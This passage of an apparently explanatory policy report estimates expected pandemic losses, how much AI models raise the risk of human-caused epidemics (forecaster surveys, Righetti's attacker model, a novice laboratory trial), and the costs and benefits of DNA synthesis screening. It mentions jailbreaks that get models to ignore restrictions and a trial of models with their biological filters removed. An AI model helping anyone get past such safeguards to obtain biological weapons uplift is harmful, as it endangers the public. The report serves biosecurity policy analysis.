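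Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, do estimate probabilities, for an event in which biological weapons cause human extinction. They use three methods, and describe all the results as initial guesses:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, against 0.05% for a natural one. This is roughly 0.02% a year for engineered pandemics.
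- An earlier risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses implied a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a resulting pandemic worldwide. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, which gives between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year.
- For biological and chemical terrorism, past attacks suggest that an attack ten times as deadly is about three times as rare. Extending that pattern to 5 billion deaths, and assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would end in extinction, gives 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

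They admit that the assumed one in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary. The extrapolation from terrorism is also weak, because most recorded attacks killed few people or none, and often used agents that do not spread. There is little reason to think the pattern in these attacks continues up to billions of deaths.

With 8 billion people alive, the lowest of these probabilities is equivalent to about 130 expected deaths a year, and the survey's to about 1.7 million. Counting future generations changes the result even more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people, so extinction would lose 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. Even at their lowest probability, the expected loss is about 256 million life-years a year, or about 5 million deaths at 50 years per death. Discounting future benefits by 1% to 5% a year reduces the benefit of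 prevention by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Better forecasts would not settle whether to count future people or how much to discount benefits to them, because those are ethical questions.

The table compares the estimates, using $11.4 million per death for the two US events and about $2 million for the global ones. It leaves out the costs of clean-up, illness and lost output.

| Event | Deaths | Value of the deaths | Kind of figure |
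|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | $57 million | Historical record |
| 100,000 people exposed to a non-contagious agent (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 413 to 32,875 | $4.7 billion to $375 billion | Scenario |
| Epidemic that takes off (Righetti) | 2.5 million (0.1 million to 10 million) | $5 trillion ($0.2 trillion to $20 trillion) | Forecast |
| NTI exercise (Severance and colleagues) | 60 million | about $120 trillion | Scenario |
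| Human extinction (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | Everyone | No meaningful value | Rough forecast of the probability |

The $120 trillion figure is more than a year of world output, and it comes from applying a method meant for very small risks to a much larger one. About 0.7% of the world's population dies in the NTI scenario, and nobody knows whether people would pay proportionally more to avoid a risk that large. The calculation is meaningless for extinction.

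### Yearly losses from natural pandemics

Two teams have used the history of natural epidemics to estimate the yearly loss they cause. Their estimates are useful for judging the possible cost of an engineered epidemic, but a safeguard against deliberate attacks would prevent none of the loss from natural epidemics.

Fan and colleagues used a tool from the insurance industry, the exceedance probability function, which gives the chance each year that an event will exceed a given size. The area under this function's curve is the expected annual loss. Suppose that each year there is a 9% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a 1% chance of one that kills 10 million, and no chance of any other size. The expected toll is 9,000 plus 100,000, or 109,000 deaths a year, and 92% of it comes from the larger epidemic, which would occur about once a century on average.

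To draw the real curve, Fan and colleagues collected estimates for influenza pandemics since the 1700s. Six of them killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, which would be 2 million to 6 million people at the 2017 population. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. An insurance model put the yearly chance of another pandemic on that scale at 0.5% to 1.0%. The fitted curve gives an expected 720,000 deaths a year. Valuing those deaths according to income and adding lost output brings the expected cost to about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Most of that cost comes from rare, severe pandemics. It is highest in lower-middle-income countries, at 1.6% of income, and lowest in high-income countries, at 0.3%.

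Glennerster and colleagues included other diseases as well as influenza. They took the relative frequency of small and large epidemics from the record since 1600, which has 271 epidemics with usable data, and the overall frequency from the most recent 20 years, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. On these figures, a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of arriving each year. They then attached three losses to each level of severity:

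- Deaths, at a worldwide average of $1.3 million each.
- Lost output, from a line that they fitted to five epidemics between 1918 and COVID-19. Output losses rise with severity raised to the power 0.46, so ten times as many deaths cause only about three times the loss.
- Lost schooling, which they set at 10/13.8 of lost output, the ratio between their figures for COVID-19.

The estimated cost is $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73% of it. The line for output loss is fitted to very few data points, and COVID-19 is well above it, so a modern pandemic may reduce output by more than the model predicts.

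The main alternative estimates run from $356 billion, if pandemics are half as likely, to $2.1 trillion. The high figure comes from lowering the discount rate from 4% to 2%, not from assuming a more dangerous world. The $712 billion is the level yearly payment with the same present value as all future losses, which grow by 1.6% a year as incomes rise. It equals the expected loss in the first year multiplied by r/(r − y), where r is the discount rate and y is the growth rate (this r is not the risk reduction in the action threshold). With r at 4%, the multiplier is 4/2.4, or 1.67, so the expected loss in the first year is about $427 billion. With r at 2%, the multiplier is 2/0.4, or 5, which turns the same $427 billion into $2.1 trillion. Removing the cap on severity, which does assume worse pandemics, raises the $712 billion to $1.5 trillion.

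Glennerster and colleagues' first-year figure of $427 billion is close to Fan and colleagues' $500 billion, but the two teams disagree about how many deaths to expect and how to value them. Glennerster and colleagues' mortality loss corresponds to about 240,000 expected deaths a year at $1.3 million each. Fan and colleagues expect about three times as many deaths but value the average one at only about $0.6 million, because most are in poorer countries. Glennerster and colleagues attribute their lower estimate of deaths partly to using recent data, since epidemics have been unusually rare over the last 20 years. Their formula gives a pandemic like 1918's about a 0.13% chance each year, well below the insurers' 0.5% to 1.0%. The totals therefore agree partly by luck, so their closeness does not confirm either one.

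### Could an engineered agent be worse than a natural one?

Using natural epidemics as a proxy makes sense only if a deliberately released agent would behave roughly like a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give reasons why it might not. In nature, deadlier diseases often spread less well, so evolution tends to work against the most lethal strains. Some existing diseases have the highest levels of spread, lethality or resistance to treatment, but none combines all three. Advances in biotechnology might let someone combine them. State weapons programs have already worked in that direction, and the Soviet program developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat than natural ones.

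Righetti points out that people trying to cause an epidemic are less likely than nature to produce a very mild one, although they may choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest. Several reviewers of Righetti's model thought that a trained biologist would choose a more dangerous virus than an amateur would, and one expected the biologist's choice to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm.

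Most past biological attacks, however, killed few people or none. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, a review of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 found a single death, and of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused 330 casualties on average, and the worst led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda both tried to develop biological weapons. Participants in the NTI exercise thought groups like these failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities stopped them in time. Some participants argued that materials, equipment and hands-on skill remain obstacles that AI cannot remove.

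A virus that someone makes and releases may still fail to spread. One of Righetti's reviewers noted that most accidental releases from laboratories have led to little spread. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus takes off at about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. Attackers also can't safely find out beforehand, since testing whether a virus spreads between people would probably expose them. Professional research groups struggle to discover new viruses with pandemic potential, and most of the experts Righetti interviewed thought a lone amateur was unlikely to succeed. Forecasters in a related survey, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical record implies. Righetti suggests that this may be because designing such a virus is very hard.

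Most of these sceptical arguments are about whether an attack succeeds, so they lower p but not L. The figure of 2.5 million deaths already excludes releases that die out, so it should be multiplied by the probability of an epidemic that takes off. If p is instead the probability of a release, the average toll is 20% of 2.5 million, or 0.5 million. Multiplying 0.5 million by the probability of an epidemic that takes off would count the failed releases twice.

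Even a small chance of a very severe epidemic affects L. In the table of 100 epidemics, suppose that engineering makes two epidemics that would have killed 20,000 people each kill 60 million each, raising the number of epidemics that severe from one to three. The median stays at 20,000, but the mean roughly doubles, from 1.1 million to 2.3 million. No one has enough data to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened, so a factor of two in L is a modest allowance for this uncertainty.

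## How much of that loss AI adds and a safeguard could prevent

An AI safeguard can prevent only part of the expected loss from epidemics. It would not reduce the $500 billion to $712 billion a year expected from natural pandemics or stop an attacker who could have succeeded without AI, and some attackers who rely on AI would get around it. The benefit to weigh against the safeguard's cost is the loss avoided by preventing epidemics that would otherwise happen because of AI.

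### From total loss to preventable loss

The calculation has four parts:

- the baseline probability, p₀, which is the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic if AI gave attackers no help;
- the added probability, p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance when attackers can use AI and there is no safeguard;
- the fraction removed, f, which is the share of the added probability that the safeguard takes away;
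- the loss per event, L.

The preventable loss each year is (p₁ − p₀) × f × L.

Suppose the chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.2% a year without AI and 0.5% with it, a safeguard removes half of the increase, and an epidemic costs $6 trillion. The expected loss is then 0.5% of $6 trillion, or $30 billion a year. AI adds $18 billion of that, and the safeguard prevents $9 billion. Crediting the safeguard with the full $30 billion would overstate its benefit more than threefold.

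In this example, the safeguard lowers the probability from 0.5% to 0.35%. The risk reduction r in the action threshold is therefore 30%, even though the safeguard removes 50% of the risk that AI adds. The more models help attackers, the higher r is for the same safeguard.

Synthesis screening can prevent more loss than the formula suggests, because it also stops attackers who never used AI. The benefit of such a measure includes any baseline loss it prevents.

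Nobody can observe p₀ or p₁ directly, because no deliberate release has caused a pandemic. Estimates come from surveys, models and experiments with volunteers.

### What forecasters expected

The most widely used figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

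The researchers then asked the experts how that answer would change if language models reached various capabilities. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount.

Most participants expected models to reach that level on the test after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The researchers think models have probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. A third condition is that AI lets 10% or 50% of non-experts make a live influenza virus in a laboratory, and no published trial has shown anything close to that.

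This forecast does not show that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Participants were imagining a model that reached this level years earlier than they expected, and some may have taken that as a sign of fast progress in general, including in practical help. After o3 passed the threshold, the institute surveyed another panel, whose median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The second panel had different members and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but its forecast suggests that forecasters do not think the test score alone raises the danger fivefold.

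In the first survey, the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. The two groups had disagreed more in a 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts for most biological catastrophes, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The exception was natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% and 0.85%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts about genetically engineered pandemics into each person's yearly risk of dying in one during a more dangerous period that scientific advances might bring. That risk is 0.0041% using the superforecasters' figures and 0.0460% using the experts', about 11 times as high.

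The paper also separates the added risk from today's baseline, which it puts at 0.002% for the superforecasters and 0.0075% for the experts. With 8 billion people, the added risk is equivalent to about 170,000 deaths a year by the superforecasters' estimates and 3.1 million by the experts', an 18-fold difference. These figures cover engineered pandemics of every kind, so AI would account for only part of the increase.

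About half of the experts' expected deaths come from the probability they assign to human extinction, which is more than 100 times what the superforecasters assign. This may explain why the two groups agreed in the later survey, which asked only whether an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people.

### Righetti's model of attacks by individuals

Righetti built a probability model for one kind of attacker, a person or group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. The model multiplies six quantities:

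1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, including detection by the police;
4. the yearly chance that such a person would try;
5. the chance that the attack would cause an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths in that epidemic.

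Righetti estimated the first four quantities separately for biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else, but gave each of the last two a single value for all three groups. The estimates draw on case studies, interviews, comparisons with other activities and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

In the model's baseline, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. Righetti then considered a future AI system that gave competent help with planning and raised the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%. The number of capable people rises to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase Righetti values at about $100 billion.

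The number of capable people grows elevenfold while the risk grows only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Based on the model's central values, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the baseline risk, while science graduates account for about 60% of the much larger risk with the AI system.

The factors in the model also reinforce each other. If the graduates' laboratory success rate alone rose to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year, and if their willingness to try alone rose to one in a million, they would stay below 33,000. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. A safeguard that lowers either factor therefore becomes more valuable as the other rises.

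Dividing $100 billion by 12,000 deaths gives about $8.3 million per death, slightly below Righetti's $8.75 million because the total is rounded. At the worldwide average of about $2 million per death, the same 12,000 deaths come to $24 billion.

The number of deaths, however, is too low for a cost-benefit calculation, because the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of simulated results and the expected loss requires the mean. Righetti's 90% interval is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year for the baseline and about 1,200 to 305,000 with AI. If these ranges are lognormal, the means are about 8,000 and 58,000, so AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. At $2 million each, those deaths cost $100 billion. The published total may therefore be about right, because its value per death, which is too high for a worldwide figure, offsets its low number of deaths.

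The intervals for the probability are also wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with powerful AI assistance. Someone at the bottom of the second range would give the same probability with AI as someone in the middle of the first would give without it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower:

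| | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance with AI | Deaths a year, baseline | Deaths a year with AI | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| The six experts only | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

The expert reviewers tripled the probability but raised expected deaths by only 40%. This is possible because each figure is the median of separate answers, and such medians need not be consistent with each other. Some reviewers' intervals for the same quantity did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably moved their estimates closer to the model's.

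The added probability in Righetti's model, 0.9 percentage points, is close to the 1.2 points in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. This is weak confirmation, because Righetti used that survey to set several of the model's values. The two estimates also differ in scope, since the survey asked about any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while Righetti counted only attacks by individuals and very small groups but included epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. Righetti regards the model's result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems, since it leaves out states and larger groups.

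### The Active Site trial

Both estimates assume that AI could greatly improve what untrained people can do in a laboratory. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, explains that by early 2025 o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in practical work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025.

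*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus and supplied the laboratory and materials.

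Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main measure, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the clearest gain was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. They also tended to get further through each procedure. In a combined analysis of all five tasks, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

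The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval for the main result allows the AI group's success rate to be up to 2.62 times the internet group's, or about 17% compared with the observed 6.6%. That gain of more than 10 percentage points is as large as the one in Righetti's scenario. But the scenario involves a harder, start-to-finish task, so the same AI assistance would probably produce a smaller gain there.

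The central estimate makes only a small difference to Righetti's model. Biologists with doctorates account for 70% of the model's baseline risk of 0.15% a year. If AI multiplies everyone else's success by 1.4, the yearly risk rises by 0.4 × 30% × 0.15%, or about 0.02 percentage points. The scenario with a powerful AI system adds 0.9 points, about 50 times as much. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial.

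### How forecasters revised their estimates

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result before they saw it. Nearly all the errors were in the same direction:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
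| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest from the result. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them are noisy.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 took part in a second survey, in which they learned the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small partly because the forecasts also cover accidents, and because much of the risk of an attack comes from people who are not novices.

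The forecasters also estimated what the yearly risk would be given different results from a future trial with better models. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks. It was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group did so and only 5% of the group without AI did, and 1.3% if 50% of the AI group did. Each extra 10 percentage points of success therefore adds about 0.2 points of yearly risk. This is far less than the 0.9 points that Righetti's model gives for a 10-point gain, although Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning and a greater willingness to try. The forecasters expected success to rise only gradually, to 7% of the AI group if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

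### Is physical skill still the barrier?

Sceptics see the trial as support for many laboratory scientists' belief that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and find hard to put into words. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out a procedure, even with supervision. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them.

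Sceptics can also argue that most people would give up too early. Righetti estimated that only about 16% of people willing to spend a month on such a project would continue for six months. In the survey behind the model, most of a novice's chance of success came from working for six months or more. An AI system would therefore have to speed up learning a great deal to help a typical novice attacker.

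Most of the strong evidence of uplift comes from computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, compares the trials published since 2023. Two from 2024 found no significant uplift. A later one found uplift ratios of 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for its Claude Sonnet 4. The largest effect came from a 2026 study of 57 novices, who were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks with AI as with the internet alone. According to Scale Labs, which ran that study with SecureBio and university researchers, the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests.

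The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from a reanalysis of the Active Site trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one task. In an early step of that task, participants used a computer to choose the right components from a list. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting this right. Only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work appeared to have a success rate of 21% (12 of 56).

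The notebooks showed that many of the 56 asked for the right components along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right components and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. The models' mistakes caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 41% may be too high for everyone, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

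Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a protection, because the necessary skills are more basic than people assume. Righetti's interviews include a similar view, that much of the evidence that tacit knowledge matters comes from the 1980s and 1990s, that laboratory methods have become simpler since then, and that some beginners learn very fast.

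Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues point out that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In Righetti's model, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the baseline, so an AI system that doubled their success without helping novices would still add about 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. The Active Site trial provides no evidence about people with biology training.

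AI systems are also starting to do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. This makes manual skill less important for anyone with access to such equipment, although a lone attacker probably would not have that access.

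Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled with a complete design task. The AI developer Reflection tested its new model with novices in a small trial, but only on writing plans. Reflection acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial did not measure laboratory skill or whether the plans would work, and its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

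The sceptics are probably right that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help. Their case is weaker for current models, which make fewer mistakes, but no published laboratory trial of comparable size shows how much difference this makes.

### How much a safeguard would remove

The best-known estimate of what safeguards could do also comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The researchers asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled 50% of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The experts' median forecast in this scenario was 1.25% a year, compared with 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. They then assumed that developers had to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). They also assumed that major economies made synthesis screening compulsory.

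With both measures in place, the median forecast fell to 0.4%. AI had raised it from a 0.3% baseline to 1.25%, so the measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added. The fraction of AI-added risk removed, f, is therefore about 89%, and the reduction in total risk, r, is 0.85/1.25, or 68%.

This estimate covers the two measures together, but a government has to decide on each one. If they work independently and equally well, each would cut the yearly probability by about 43%. The first to be introduced would lower it from 1.25% to 0.71%, a reduction of 0.54 percentage points, and the second would lower it to 0.40%, a reduction of only 0.31 points. The value of a safeguard therefore depends on which others are already in place, and adding up separate estimates for each would count some of the same prevented attacks twice.

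A law requiring a safeguard may also prevent less loss than the safeguard itself does, because some companies already use safeguards voluntarily. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude for worrying biological research, although no law required it to. A law would add protection mainly at companies that do less. Withholding one model also prevents very little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Reflection measured the added risk of releasing its model by comparing it with Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of with the internet alone.

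No one has checked the 89% against real events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of an expert workshop, calls checking such forecasts against outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It warns that even the human estimates are uncertain because groups of experts disagree. Experts who expect AI to add a lot of risk may also be too optimistic about how well companies and governments would carry out the safeguards.

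The table applies the 89% to each estimate of added risk. It uses a loss of $6.4 trillion per epidemic, which is Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, at worldwide values, plus lost output.

| Estimate | Baseline | With AI | Added by AI | Risk reduction (r) | Preventable loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model with the uplift from the Active Site trial (1.4 times) | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.02 points | about 10% | $1 billion |
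| Parry and colleagues' forecasters, if 25% of novices succeed with AI | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 points | 51% | $23 billion |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 75% | $29 billion |
| Righetti's scenario | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.9 points | 77% | $52 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if 50% of non-experts succeed | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 68% | $54 billion |

All of these figures are far below the $712 billion a year for natural pandemics. The top row describes roughly what AI added for novices in mid-2025, and the other rows describe capabilities that models may have by now. The figures would be higher with means instead of medians. In Righetti's scenario, the mean added probability is about 2.3 percentage points, which would raise the preventable loss to about $130 billion.

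If a safeguard removed 45% of the added risk instead of 89%, every figure in the last column would roughly halve. The estimate of the added risk could change the result about fiftyfold, so a large laboratory trial with current models, including participants with some training in biology, would reduce the uncertainty more than another estimate of how well safeguards work.

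## What screening of DNA and RNA orders costs and saves

Economists have studied the screening of DNA and RNA orders more thoroughly than the other safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats. Two published studies, one for the European Union and one for the United Kingdom, compare the costs and benefits of extending the checks many companies already make.

Software that compares orders with sequences from dangerous organisms is cheap, and several tools are free, as Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) explain in *Competitive Compliance*. The larger expense is paying skilled staff to review the orders that the software flags. Many large companies screen voluntarily, but experts estimate that about 20% of orders go unscreened.

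### Current rules in the UK, the US and the EU

Governments can recommend screening, make it a condition of public funding or require it by law.

The UK government recommends screening in its voluntary 2024 guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament that officials were still monitoring how many companies and buyers follow the guidance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). In July, ministers reported on progress with the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) and said they would decide within 12 months whether to give the guidance legal force.

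The United States makes screening a condition of research funding. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), an executive order in 2025 overrode earlier policies and left the future of screening uncertain. A new national policy followed on November 5, 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 bases or more. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology must enforce them without full funding.

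Biosecurity specialists welcomed the American policy but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it leaves out researchers without federal funding and that a determined buyer could get around the length limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the requirement to all buyers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for a law in both parties and in the industry but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

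The EU has no binding screening rule yet. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but the act still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member governments. The Commission made the proposal without the usual impact assessment, and its staff instead wrote an analytical document that includes a cost-benefit assessment.

### RAND's results for three policies

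RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies for the EU: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research grants, and a legal requirement for everyone. It counts only changes from current practice, so it does not treat the screening that companies already do as a benefit of any policy.

The model covers ten years, discounts future amounts at 4% a year and has more than 200 inputs, such as the number of orders, the time needed to check a customer and the chance of a pandemic. Many inputs are uncertain, so RAND gave each of them a range of values. It then drew one value at random from every range, calculated the expected costs and benefits, and repeated this 1,000 times. Repeating the analysis with different random numbers changed individual estimates by about 5% to 10% but did not change the ranking of the policies.

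RAND's headline estimate is that mandatory screening would cost about €1 billion and yield €5.5 billion a year, or about €6 for every €1. RAND describes these as yearly figures over ten years, but they match its estimates for 2036, the final year, when the market is largest. The ten-year averages are lower, but the ratio is about the same.

| Policy | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit | Cost in 2036 | Benefit in 2036 | Average benefit per €1 | Attacks stopped |
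|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | €38 million | €180 million | €49 million | €240 million | €4.7 | 1% |
| Conditional on EU funding | €140 million | €920 million | €190 million | €1.3 billion | €6.6 | 6% |
| Mandatory | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €980 million | €5.5 billion | €6.2 | 35% |

Moving from the conditional policy to the mandatory one would cost an extra €520 million a year and bring an extra €3.2 billion in benefits, so the extra spending also returns about €6 per €1. The new American policy is closest to the conditional one, which in the EU would deliver less than a quarter of the mandatory policy's benefits. That fraction could differ in the United States, where federal funding may reach a different share of the market.

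The benefits rise faster than coverage because a buyer who knows about screening can keep looking for a company that does not screen. If half of all companies did not screen, a buyer who tried five at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that didn't. If only 5% did not screen, the chance would be 23%. RAND assumes such buyers can make only a limited number of attempts before they give up or the authorities catch them.

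Under the mandatory policy, most of the attacks that still succeed use foreign suppliers. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that screening remains uneven worldwide and that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no legal duty to screen. An EU rule could lead international suppliers to apply the same checks to all their customers. RAND estimates that this would raise the EU's benefits by about 50%. It considers the effect plausible but leaves it out of its main results.

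The range around the mandatory policy's average is €300 million to €14.8 billion a year for benefits and €150 million to €1.7 billion for costs. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7% of the draws, most of which used a low value for the chance of a pandemic.

The chance that the policy never prevents anything is far higher than the 7%. RAND assumes that a COVID-scale event would cost the EU around €20 trillion, so an average benefit of €4.1 billion a year equals a 0.02% yearly chance of preventing one, or about 0.2% over ten years. The EU would almost certainly spend €6.6 billion over the decade without preventing a pandemic. On RAND's figures the policy is still worthwhile, because a 0.2% chance of avoiding a €20 trillion loss is worth €40 billion.

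### Where the costs come from

The average cost of mandatory screening is €660 million a year. Lost research accounts for €310 million, the companies that screen bear €270 million, researchers' paperwork costs €69 million, and public administration and enforcement cost about €19 million.

A false positive is a legitimate order or request that a safeguard flags, delays or refuses. RAND expects companies to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders, and to release 95% to 99% of those after a review. Companies now wrongly reject fewer than 0.001% of orders, but RAND thinks legal liability would make them more cautious, and that they would reject between 0.01% and 0.11% of the orders they screen.

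The main costs can be traced for a million newly screened orders, using the middle of each range:

- **Reviews.** Companies flag 2.25% of the orders, or 22,500, and RAND assumes that each review costs €100. The direct cost is €2.25 million.
- **Overheads.** RAND adds indirect costs, such as legal advice and lower productivity. It uses a Canadian estimate that a 1% rise in compliance costs relative to a firm's size lowers labour productivity by 0.087%, and it assumes that these costs start at about 5% of revenue. Each €1 of direct cost then brings €1.74 of indirect cost (0.087 divided by 0.05), which raises the total to about €6.2 million.
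- **Missing orders.** Companies reject 3% of the flagged orders, or 675. RAND also expects orders to fall by 0.6%, or 6,000, because of higher prices, researchers' fear of legal trouble and projects moving abroad. At €1,000 for each missing order, the loss is about €6.7 million.

The total is about €13 per order. At roughly 45 million orders a year, the same calculation comes close to RAND's totals for lost research and company costs. Rejected orders account for a tenth of the missing orders, so discouraging researchers from ordering costs far more than rejecting their orders.

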